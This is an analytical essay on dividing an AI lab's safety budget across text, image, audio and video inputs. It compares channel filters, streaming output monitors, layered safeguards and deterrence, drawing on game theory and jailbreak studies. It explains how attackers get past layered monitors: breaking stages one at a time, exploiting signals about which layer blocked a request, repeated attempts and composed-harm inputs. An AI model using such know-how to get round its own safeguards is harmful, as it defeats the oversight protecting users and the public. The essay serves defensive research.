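|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 |

A lab that defends four channels separately is in the bottom row. If it could spend the same budget on a defence that covered all four at full strength, it would move to the top row, which would take four times the budget with separate defences. A weaker shared defence can still help. If each unit of it is worth a fraction e of a unit of channel defence, α becomes Y/(eX), which is better than 4Y/X whenever e is above ¼. The $740 threshold is derived in the same way, adjusted for channels that cost different amounts to protect.

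Having fewer targets may also deter attacks. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) studies a related contest in which each side pays for the effort it uses instead of having a fixed budget. If the defender has enough at stake compared with the attacker, the attacker sometimes doesn't strike at all, and this becomes more likely as the number of targets falls.

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn extend the classical contest to defences that work against several kinds of attack. The defender has several resources, and an effectiveness matrix gives the value wⱼᵢ of one unit of resource j against attack i. If the defender sends an amount xᵢⱼ of resource j against attack i, it wins when

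w₁ᵢxᵢ₁ + w₂ᵢxᵢ₂ + … ≥ yᵢ for every attack i.

The attacker has a separate budget Yᵢ for each kind of attack, so the extension doesn't include the classical contest as a special case. The defender's chance of winning follows the same formula as before, but with

α = Y₁/z₁ + … + Yₙ/zₙ,

where zᵢ is the average effective defence against attack i, and the defender divides its resources so as to make α as small as possible. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove this for two kinds of attack, with one specialist and one flexible resource. In a numerical test with five kinds, their upper and lower bounds were almost identical.

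Dividing a resource is different from sharing it. Suppose the attacker has a budget of 3 for attack 1 and 1 for attack 2. The defender has 2 units of a specialist resource that works only against attack 1, and 4 units of a flexible resource with effectiveness 0.8 against attack 1 and 1 against attack 2. The table applies the formula to three ways the flexible resource might work. The defender's budgets are invented.

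| Use of the flexible resource | Defence against attack 1 | Defence against attack 2 | Chance that the defender wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against attack 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.29 |
| Divided between the two | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Covers both at once | 5.2 | 4.0 | 0.59 |

The extended contest allows the first two uses. It suits a team of safety engineers, who cannot spend the same hour on both audio and images. But safety training that carries over to images still protects text, as in the last row. The contest therefore understates the value of a fully shared defence, here by about 20 percentage points.

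### When harmless inputs are harmful together

In both the running example and the contest, each channel is a separate way in, so the system is only as safe as its least protected channel. Neither covers requests whose parts are harmless alone but harmful together. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced a benchmark of such requests. It has 167 items in nine areas, including self-harm, illegal activities and privacy, according to *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). In one item, a user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", and the picture suggests that the friend may not be able to use both. A filter that checks the text and the picture separately would pass both.

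Separate filters can also flag harmless requests. An image filter may classify a picture of a wound as violent content if it doesn't process the user's accompanying question about first aid.

Models still handle these combinations badly. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that four open models gave unsafe answers to 47–70% of the benchmark's items. Larger models were not reliably safer. A Qwen3-VL model with 32 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 54% of items, compared with 47% for one with 8 billion. They also inspected 200 of the smaller model's failures, half of them on requests where only the picture was unsafe. In 37% of the failures, the model seemed to overlook the danger in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous detail without treating it as a safety matter.

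One proposed defence works inside the shared model. It finds the difference in internal activity between harmful text that the model refuses and risky combinations of inputs that it doesn't, refines that difference with about 500 examples, and adds it to the internal activity while the model processes an input. Unsafe answers on the benchmark fell, but still made up 20–41% of the total, depending on the model. On the smaller Qwen3-VL model, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the improvement did not come only from refusing more.

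Newer benchmarks test for the same problem in other kinds of system. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) covers systems that generate audio and video, and uses the term "composed harm" for requests in which no single input is harmful. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) includes a similar category for unified multimodal models. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (October 2026) still describes models as particularly susceptible to such requests. It adds that long reasoning can lead a model to an unsafe answer, and proposes training models to ask a clarifying question when the combined meaning is unclear.

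Combined harm is a problem for any model of safety as a minimum over channels, but it strengthens the case for shared defences, because only a safeguard that checks all the inputs together can detect it. The running example can include combined harm by counting each combination of channels as an extra route, which adds 11 routes for four channels. Suppose that these routes start with no protection and that defences on single channels do nothing for them. Then only the shared defence can raise the system's lowest break cost, so the lab should spend all 135 units on it, however little each unit adds. If each unit adds just $500, well below the $740 threshold, the lowest break cost would reach $67,500.

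That is an extreme case, and the benchmarks do not measure how close real systems are to it. Many of their items concern careless advice to ordinary users, but the lab's most dangerous opponent is someone deliberately seeking help with a weapon. That person does not need to split a request between a sentence and a picture if a plain spoken request already works. Such an attacker will have more reason to combine inputs once each channel is well protected on its own.

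## The case for checking what comes out

A harmful request can reach a model as a typed question, a photograph, a recording or a mixture of these, but nobody can use the model's answer until it leaves the system, so a lab can check the output. If the system answers only in text, one output monitor covers all four input channels and every combination of them, including the combinations that single-channel filters miss. It also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as it recognises the resulting answer as harmful.

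Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *MLLM-Protector* that images vary continuously, so safety training cannot cover them as thoroughly as it covers text. They add that recognising a harmful answer is much easier than generating a safe one, so a small detector may be enough. When they trained the model LLaVA-7B on about 60,000 safe examples with images, the success rate of one kind of image attack rose slightly, from 61% to 64%. A detector that read only the answers, paired with a second model that rewrote the harmful ones, worked better. Attack success had ranged from 12% for text to 61% for the worst images, and this pair reduced the range to between 6% and 13%. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, which is an easy test for a monitor, but the type of input made much less difference once the check was in place.

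*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) supports the same argument with an artificial experiment in which an answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". Models trained to avoid the word did so for more than 90% of ordinary questions, but for at most 3.5% once an attacker had optimised prompts against them. Training on such attacks helped only until the attacker adapted, and the input defences tested also failed. A filter that rejects every answer containing "purple" cannot fail this test, because its rule is the same as the definition of harm. Nobody has such a definition for dangerous biology. The weak point therefore moves from the input to the definition, because an attacker can look for an answer that is harmful but acceptable under the monitor's definition.

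### From a growing answer to a blocked one

The simplest monitor judges an answer only once it is complete, which *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) calls full detection. This works well for pictures. OpenAI's monitor for its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, checks the text and images going in, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. But chatbots usually display text while the model is still writing. According to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), the lab can either hold the answer back until the check is finished, which makes users wait, or show it immediately and risk exposing harmful text before the monitor has reached a decision.

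A streaming monitor reduces this problem by judging the answer as it grows. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built one at Anthropic from a language model with an added component that produces a score. Each time the guarded model writes a token, the monitor uses the answer so far to score the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the score is above a set threshold, the system stops the answer. The monitor stores its earlier calculations, so it doesn't reprocess the whole answer each time.

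The system also has to stop an answer once the monitor flags it. When Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break this system for cash rewards, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but causes more false refusals, and when every token is scored, a single odd word could end a harmless answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the scores over 16 tokens during training and uses a running average in operation. Harmful and harmless answers can also share an opening, and ordinary training would push its score towards 50% although nothing in it is harmful. The paper's method gives more weight to the tokens that the monitor scores as most likely to be harmful, so harmless openings can receive a low score.

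Kavumba and colleagues instead train their monitor, StreamGuard, to forecast harm. They take a partial answer, have four other models continue it four times each, and have a judge score the 16 results. StreamGuard learns to predict the average score. An answer that has promised dangerous instructions but not yet given any already scores high, because most continuations would supply them. On 813 unsafe answers, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% by the end of the sentence that human or automatic labelling had marked as unsafe, and missed 4.9%. A monitor of the same size that looked for harm in the text so far stopped 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%.

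Running a large monitor on every token takes a lot of computation, so Cunningham and colleagues use two stages. A probe on the guarded model's internal activity checks every exchange with almost no extra computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm only leads to another check. In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05% of requests. The system added only 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of monitors.

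### Reading the answer alone or the whole exchange

When a multimodal system answers in text, a monitor that reads only the answer needs to understand only text, even if the request was a video. But an answer can look harmless when read without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced their separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer in the context of the request. Testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query, but the new classifier needed about 50% more computation.

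An exchange classifier also has to process any picture or recording in the request. It may then need its own image and audio encoders, which have weaknesses too, and an input that misleads the model could also mislead the classifier. An early multimodal system, *AnyMAL* (2023), limited this problem by using one classifier for the input image, another for the input and output text, and a third for the image and the answer together. Only the third had to process two modalities at once, and it was meant to catch harmless parts that combine into something harmful.

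A probe can also provide the context, since the model's internal activity while it writes already reflects everything it has received. A probe needs very little extra compute, but it depends on the same encoders as the model. If a flaw in one of them causes the model to process a dangerous picture as harmless, the probe may miss the danger too. A lab that wants a monitor to compensate for weak inputs must weigh the benefit of context against that of a check that doesn't share the model's flaws.

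### What a second layer is worth

Labs rely on the combined effect of several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's own resistance to jailbreaks as one layer and says that classifiers and other safeguards make successful attacks much harder. But as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

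Let m be the break cost of the weakest input channel and o the break cost of the monitor. How they combine depends on what the attacker has to do:

- If whatever beats the stronger layer also beats the weaker one, protection is max(m, o). This is Varian's best shot, in which only the highest wall matters.
- If the attacker can defeat one layer and then work on the other, protection is m + o.
- If a single try has to get past both layers by chance, the probabilities multiply. When each try costs c, a layer that lets through a share p of tries has a break cost of c/p, so the two together have a break cost of mo/c.

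Suppose each of two layers lets through one try in 100. The attacker needs about 100 tries under the first rule and about 10,000 under the third. But an attacker who can tell when a try has passed the first layer can keep the part that worked and change the rest, which takes about 100 tries per layer, or 200 in total.

In the running example, whose numbers are all invented, suppose that each unit spent on the output monitor adds $2,000 to its break cost, up to a limit of $54,000 at 27 units. If the lab takes those 27 units from the input channels, it has 108 left for them. It can spend 8 on text, 20 on images and 40 each on audio and video, which brings the break cost of every input channel to $80,000 instead of $100,000.

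| Rule | Tries needed if each layer lets through 1 in 100 | Break cost without a monitor | Break cost after moving 27 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stronger layer matters | 100 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Each layer can be defeated in turn | 200 | $100,000 | $134,000 |
| One try must pass both by chance | 10,000 | $100,000 | $4.3 million, at $1,000 a try |

If the costs add, the monitor is a good purchase, because each unit spent on it adds $2,000 to the break cost, compared with $740 across the input channels. If only the stronger layer matters, the lab has weakened its stronger layer to build a weaker one, and it would do better to keep all its money in the inputs. If the monitor kept improving at the same rate, the lab would do better to spend all 135 units on it instead, for a break cost of $270,000.

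Many attacks will probably fall between the first two rules, since some of the work that defeats the input safeguards also helps against the monitor. Suppose the attacker still has to pay a share s of the monitor's break cost after getting past the input safeguards. The total is then 80 + 54s thousand dollars, which exceeds the original 100 if s is above 0.37. The two layers can therefore overlap, but the lab needs to know whether getting past the input safeguards removes less than about 63% of the monitor's break cost.

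### When the odds really multiply

The third rule gives by far the highest figure, but it applies only if the attacker has no easier method. At one dollar a try, it would put the break cost in the running example at more than $4 billion. An attacker who could work on the layers separately for $134,000 would not pay that. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that McKenzie and colleagues defeated a chain of safeguards this year by breaking its stages one after another.

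Whether an attacker can do this depends partly on what the system reveals. An identical refusal from every layer reveals less than a message that shows which layer responded. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a safety classifier blocks a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to a less capable model and users can see the switch. This is more useful to an honest user than a bare refusal, but it also shows an attacker that a classifier blocked the request.

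Multiplying the odds also assumes that the layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula for two layers that check the same input. If they let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.01, even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit:

| Correlation ρ | Average tries to pass both layers |
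|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 5,000 |
| 0.1 | about 920 |
| 0.5 | about 200 |
| 1 | 100 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore helps the attacker as much as being able to work on each layer separately. The layers in a real system could easily be correlated, because some requests are harder to recognise as harmful whatever form they take. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a stack of seven safeguards let through more attacks than the results for its separate parts implied.

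An additional layer can still be worthwhile when its failures are correlated with those of the other layers, as long as it stops some attacks they would let through. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The output classifier thus stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the other two layers. To tell whether the failures were independent, we would also need to know what share of all the attacks it would have stopped by itself.

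### Does a monitor make a weak input matter less?

The lab can completely ignore a weak input under only one of the three rules, the one in which only the stronger layer matters. Under that rule, if the monitor is stronger than every input channel, improving the weakest channel doesn't raise the system's break cost, and the lab could launch an unprotected video channel without lowering it.

If the costs add, raising the weakest channel by $1,000 raises the system's break cost by $1,000, with or without a monitor. The lab should still bring its channels to equal break costs, but a monitor reduces the loss from dividing the budget badly. In the running example, an even split of the budget gives a break cost of $67,500 without a monitor, a third less than the best division. With 27 units in the monitor and the other 108 split evenly, the weakest channels have a break cost of $54,000 and the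 system has one of $108,000, a fifth less than the $134,000 the lab could have had. An output monitor therefore partly protects a lab that doesn't know which of its channels is weakest.

If the odds multiply, doubling the break cost of the weakest channel doubles that of the whole system. The weakest channel therefore matters as much, proportionally, as it would without the monitor, although the total break cost may be high enough to deter most attackers. A strong monitor justifies neglecting an input only if it would stop attackers just as well without the input safeguards.

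### The argument for limiting what a system can do

Sun and colleagues make a more general argument for protecting the exit. They compare defences that make a model harder to mislead, such as removing noise from images or improving its training, with defences that restrict what the system is permitted to do. They count filters on outputs among the restrictions. Their reasoning adapts the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a noisy communication channel can carry information reliably:

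C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

In the original theorem, B is the available frequency range, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. Sun and colleagues use C for "harm capacity", the highest rate at which an attacker can force the system into unauthorised behaviour. In their version, B is the set of paths that information and actions can take through the system, and γ = S/N is the strength of the attack. According to their theorem, when the attacker's strength is unbounded, limits on B are strictly better than defences that reduce γ.

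The proof compares how quickly harm capacity changes with each quantity:

∂C/∂γ = B / ((1 + γ) ln 2) and ∂C/∂B = log₂(1 + γ).

As γ grows, the derivative with respect to γ shrinks towards zero and the derivative with respect to B keeps rising. So against a strong attack, weakening the attack slightly achieves almost nothing, while removing a path achieves more than it would against a weak attack. If B falls to zero, harm capacity is zero however strong the attack is. For example, with B = 8 and γ = 1,023, harm capacity is 80. Halving B reduces it to 40, but halving γ reduces it only to 72. To reach 40 by weakening the attack, the lab would have to cut γ to 31, a 33-fold reduction.

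The intuition is sensible, because a system with no access to email cannot send a harmful email, whatever an attacker puts into it. But the theorem depends on the choice of formula. If harm capacity were simply B × γ, halving either quantity would halve the harm and there would be no asymmetry. Sun and colleagues defend the logarithm by pointing out that models need much more training data to withstand attacks than to perform well on ordinary inputs. This suggests that robust training will be expensive, but it does not establish how harm depends on the strength of an attack. They describe their use of the theorem as an "interpretive abstraction", which is more accurate than calling it a proof about real systems.

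The two derivatives also can't be compared directly because they have different units. One measures the change in harm per unit of attack strength and the other per unit of bandwidth. A lab needs to know how much harm each defence prevents per dollar. Suppose the same money could either halve γ or cut B by 5%. With the numbers above, halving γ reduces harm capacity from 80 to 72, while cutting B reduces it only to 76. Weakening the attack is then the better purchase, even though the attack is strong. The two defences would be equal if the money bought a 10% cut in B.

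Measuring in fixed steps also exaggerates the diminishing returns. Taking one unit off γ achieves less and less as the attack gets stronger, but halving γ lowers harm capacity by about B (here 8) against any strong attack. That reduction becomes a smaller share of the total as the attack gets stronger, so some of the asymmetry remains within the formula, though much less than the derivatives suggest.

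The meaning of B is also unclear. In the theorem, a good defence lowers B, but elsewhere Sun and colleagues define bandwidth as the capacity for safe, authorised actions and describe safety filters as raising it. If B covers everything the system can do, reducing it to zero means switching the system off. If B covers only harmful actions, reducing it to zero requires some way to tell which actions are harmful, which is the definition problem from the "purple" experiment. Removing a tool avoids that problem because the system no longer has to judge how someone wants to use it. An output monitor still faces the problem because it blocks only the answers it recognises. The theorem therefore supports hard limits, such as removing a tool, better than it supports output monitors, which an attacker may also be able to mislead.

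Broad restrictions burden legitimate users too. Sun and colleagues tested filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a system processes. One filter brought attack success close to zero but flagged 69% of harmless material. A simpler method of their own flagged 33%. The best detector caught every attack and flagged only 1% of harmless material, but it required a model specially trained for the task.

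Anthropic accepted a similar burden when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In August 2026, after retraining the classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow, Anthropic reported that the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model had fallen by about 85%. The classifier still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists cannot use the model for much of their work. For a lab dividing its budget, an output check means losing this use as well as spending units on the monitor. A shared monitor can impose that loss on every input channel, including those already well protected.

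## The case for raising the attacker's cost

Filters, safety training and output monitors all let some attacks through, and a persistent attacker will probably find one that works. A fourth view is that the lab should accept this and aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it, rather than try to make any channel unbreakable. A weak channel then matters only if some attacker would gain enough from exploiting it to justify the cost.

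### Why the defender cannot find every flaw

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses a numerical example to show why attackers have the advantage. In the example, a large program has one million bugs, and each takes an average of one billion hours of testing to find. A tester therefore finds one of the bugs about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy, an attacker who can do 1,000 hours of testing a year, finds about one a year.

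Brian, the defender, has 10,000,000 hours of testing a year and finds about 10,000 bugs. That is 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed the one Paddy found. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but those figures would take ten times as much testing, and correcting them strengthens his argument.) Brian would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding the bug that Paddy found in one year.

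With the same numbers, a defender can slow Paddy down without finding every bug. Fixing 1% of the bugs raises the time Paddy needs only from 1,000 hours to 1,010. A single fix that removes half of them, such as a new compiler that prevents a common type of error, doubles it to 2,000. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100,000 hours, or 100 helpers. Anderson also suggests making the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely, though he doubts that software companies would accept the inconvenience.

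*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives formulas for how much time a broad fix saves. If a system is open to 1,000 attacks and each round of testing picks one at random, blocking them all one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each fix blocks a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds. For a multimodal model, a fix that works in every modality could save time in the same way.

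Majumdar and Chavan also prove that testing and repair will eventually close every attack on a fixed, finite list, provided that each open attack keeps some minimum chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. But the list grows as systems handle longer conversations or gain new tools or modalities. The lab may then eventually repair each attack and still have others open at every moment.

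A defence can be useful without removing any flaws, by making attacks less profitable. Gaynor gives examples from ordinary software in *The worst truism in information security*. Sandboxing forces an attacker to combine several flaws, scrambling stored passwords makes them less valuable to a thief, and detecting intruders shortens the time they have.

### Who gives up first

Varian models a contest in which the probability that the system holds depends on the defender's effort x minus the attacker's effort y. The outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to the value of winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep the attacker out. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker makes just enough effort to keep it there.

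In an invented example, a unit of effort costs each side $1, and winning is worth $100 to the defender and $20 to the attacker. The ratio of cost to value is 0.01 for the defender and 0.05 for the attacker, so the attacker gives up. If defence became ten times as expensive, the defender's ratio would rise to 0.1 and the attacker would have the advantage.

This result has a problem. Varian assumes that each further unit of defence adds less protection than the one before. Since only the difference between the efforts matters, each further unit of attack must then do more damage than the one before, which favours an all-out attack. If the system holds with probability 1 − e^(−(x − y)), the defender in the example stops at 4.61 units. The attacker could match that for $4.61, make the system fail for certain and gain $20. The attacker does better by giving up only if it cannot manage more than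 about 2.7 units. The outcome therefore depends on the limits on each side's effort as well as on relative costs.

### A race to find the flaw

Majumdar and Chavan's game avoids this problem because the attacker's returns diminish too. The defender first decides how much to invest in finding and repairing flaws. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. Both then race to find the same flaw. The game uses these quantities:

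- a is the attacker's search effort, r is the rate at which one unit of effort finds the flaw, and c_A is the cost of that unit.
- v is the attacker's benefit per unit of time while the flaw stays usable.
- m is the rate at which the defender finds and fixes the flaw before anyone exploits it.
- μ is the rate at which the defender repairs the system after a successful attack, so a compromise lasts 1/μ on average.

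The attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m), so its expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A a.

The first small amount of effort earns vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c_A per unit. Later effort earns less, so if the first isn't worth its cost, none is. The attacker therefore stays away when

mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c_A.

Below that threshold, the attacker chooses the effort that earns the most, and the probability of a compromise is 1 − √(mμ/θ). Dividing this by μ gives the expected time that the system spends compromised. With θ = 4, the results are:

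| Discovery rate m | Repair rate μ | Probability of compromise | Expected time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling either rate lowers the probability of compromise by the same amount, but faster repair also shortens the compromises that still happen. The defender can also reduce θ from 4 to 2, either with an input filter that halves the attacker's rate of finding flaws or with a rule that doubles the cost of each attempt. With m and μ both at 1, this lowers the probability of compromise to 0.29.

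A lab should be careful about judging its defences by how hard people attack them. In this game, better discovery by the lab can at first make the attacker search harder to keep up, even though the probability of compromise falls.

### When deterrence costs more than it saves

A defender who can deter an attack may still do better not to. Let L be the defender's loss per unit of time compromised and κ the lowest cost of raising m by one unit, and keep the repair rate fixed. Majumdar and Chavan find three regimes. If discovery is expensive, the defender buys no more of it and accepts the risk. If the price is moderate, it buys some, and the attacks continue at a lower rate. If discovery is cheap enough, it buys exactly the amount that deters the attacker. When its existing defences do not already deter, this last choice is best only if

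κ ≤ L/(2θ).

With L = 8, θ = 4 and both rates starting at 1, deterrence is worthwhile up to κ = 1, and any extra discovery is worthwhile only below κ = 2. The table shows the expected loss plus the spending on discovery.

| Cost κ of raising m by 1 | Total cost with no extra discovery | Total cost with deterrence | Lowest total cost and how to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.5, by deterring |
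| 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.8, by raising m to about 1.8 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 4.0, by adding nothing |

In the middle row, deterrence costs more than leaving the system as it is, because each further unit of discovery prevents less harm than the one before but costs the same. If the defender can also pay for faster repair, at 2 per unit of μ, the best plan is to spend most of the money on repair. The probability of compromise stays at one third, but the expected time compromised falls from 0.33 to 0.20 and the total cost from 3.8 to 3.0.

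These values are illustrative, and L is especially uncertain for an AI lab. If L includes harm to other people and is ten times as large, deterrence is worthwhile up to κ = 10.

### Deterrence across four channels

The game has a single race, but a simple extension shows how this view could change how a lab divides its budget. Suppose each of the four input channels has its own race and discovery rate, while one response team repairs compromises from all of them. The lab must then bring the product of the discovery and repair rates, m × μ, up to θ on every channel. Let θ be 4, let all rates start at 1, and let raising any rate by 1 cost one unit. With one channel, the cheapest deterrent is to raise both rates to 2, which costs 2. With four channels, the same plan costs 5, because the lab has to pay for discovery four times. Raising only the repair rate, from 1 to 4, costs 3 and deters attacks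 on every channel.

Repair therefore protects every channel, and each added channel makes it a better investment relative to testing the channels separately. But this holds only if the lab notices the compromise and the repair stops the harm.

The lab should still equalise break costs across its channels, but to deter attackers it only has to raise them above what success is worth to those attackers. In the running example, whose numbers are all invented, the lab can bring all four channels to $100,000 with its 135 units. If success is worth $80,000 to the likely attackers, about 108 units are enough to make an attack unprofitable, and the lab can spend the other 27 on something else, such as faster repair. If success is worth $150,000, the lab can't deter them however it divides its budget among the four channels' own defences. It could deter them by withholding video, because it could then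 bring the other three channels to about $159,000.

### What an attack costs in practice

The case for raising the attacker's cost depends on measuring that cost. The attack success rate does not measure effort, so *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) divides the average effort spent on a harmful request by the success rate to get the effort per success. Its defence trains a model to consider both a harmless and a harmful reading of the whole conversation before answering. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the defence reduced the average success rate of seven attack methods from 74.9% to 14.5%. The effort per success rose by a factor of 3.1 to 122, depending on the method.

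The smallest of these factors may matter most, since an attacker can avoid a method that the defence handles well. Another defence in the same tests multiplied the effort needed for one method by 31 but for another by only 1.1. The factors do not show which method takes the least effort overall, because Miah and colleagues measured effort in conversation turns for some methods and in attempts or search steps for others. Converting these measurements into money or working time would make them comparable.

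Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes how long experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute took to find universal jailbreaks for two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public, and the second took more than seven hours. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

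Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Protection also varied with the subject. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Breaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026, which measured the attacker's cost in dollars, also found large differences between companies.

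Hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of the attacker's cost. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, the attacker's cost will depend more on computing and access to the model than on skilled labour. The 10 minutes needed for the first model also show how much less work an attack takes once somebody has published it. A lab that wants to keep attacks difficult has to fix known jailbreaks quickly as well as make new ones hard to find.

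### How success grows with repeated attempts

Repeated attempts are often the simplest way to put more resources into an attack. Miah and colleagues tested this with an automated attacker that made up to ten separate attempts at each harmful request.

| Model | Success within 3 attempts | Within 5 | Within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| Llama with the new defence | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% |
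| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 68.3% | 80.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 with the new defence | 5.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% |

On the Llama model, the attacker made an average of 3.5 attempts per request without the defence and 8.0 with it, counting requests that never succeeded. Dividing these averages by the success rates gives about 3.9 attempts per success without the defence and 21 with it. On Qwen3, attempts per success rose from about 3.5 to 55. The defence therefore increased attempts per success much more than attempts per request.

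In 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported that an attacker's success rate follows a power law in the number of random variations of a request tried. If so, a lab could test a hundred attempts and predict the result of thousands. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) challenges this with a model in which some requests are much harder to get through than others. The attacker succeeds first on the easy requests, so the requests left for later attempts are harder.

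Biroli's fitted values imply roughly these results for one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The middle column shows the results if every request had the same 5% chance of success on each attempt.

| Attempts per request | Success if all requests were equally hard | Success in Biroli's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

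The attacker's remaining failures fall by a factor of about 2 between 10 and 100 attempts, then by factors of 5 and 17 over the next two tenfold increases. Under a power law, the factor would stay constant, so a lab that extrapolated a power law from the early trend would overestimate its safeguards.

Variation between requests also affects break cost. An average success rate of 5% suggests that one success takes 20 attempts. In Biroli's model, a request of median difficulty takes about 81 attempts, and the average over all requests is about 380 because the hardest ones take so many. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer needs far fewer attempts than one who needs a particular answer. A lab should therefore measure the break cost of its most dangerous requests separately.

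These experiments used only text and small open models. Images and audio could have a different mix of easy and hard requests, so two channels with the same success rate on one attempt could have very different rates after a thousand. To compare the channels' break costs, a lab would need to measure how the success rate on each grows with the number of attempts.

### Why attackers leave many weak points alone

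Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, raise a broader objection to looking for the weakest link. If attackers exploited every weakness, most internet users would be harmed every year, but most are not. They explain that someone who attacks millions of people has to profit on average. A few people use their dog's name as their bank password, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth, so a profit-seeking attacker has no reason to exploit this weakness.

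*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) divides the attacker's costs into finding suitable victims, getting past their defences and turning access into money. Finding victims can be prohibitively expensive. If one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Turning access into money is also hard. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, and a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

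There is evidence that attackers ignore many openings. Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that the high initial cost of developing an attack would make mass attackers selective. Data on two million attack signatures supported this. Attackers tended to use only one vulnerability per version of a program, preferred easily exploited ones, and were slow to adopt new ones.

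For an AI lab, this argument applies only in part. An attacker doesn't need to search for a victim, because popular models are easy to find. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can easily reuse it, so it can spread in a way that guessing dogs' names cannot. But the attacker still has to turn the model's answers into something valuable. Suppose a jailbreak costs $1,000 to find and lets a fraudster earn an extra $50 a day. The fraudster loses $500 if the lab fixes it after 10 days, but gains $500 if the fix takes 30 days. For this kind of misuse, a lab could tolerate a fairly weak audio channel as long as it fixes known jailbreaks quickly.

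### An attacker who needs only one success

Herley notes that the profit constraint disappears if the prize is infinitely valuable or attacks cost nothing. No real prize is infinite, but a group seeking a weapon that could kill thousands of people may value success far above any cost a lab could impose. It also does not need to profit on average over many attacks. Such a group could therefore use a weak point that every fraudster ignores.

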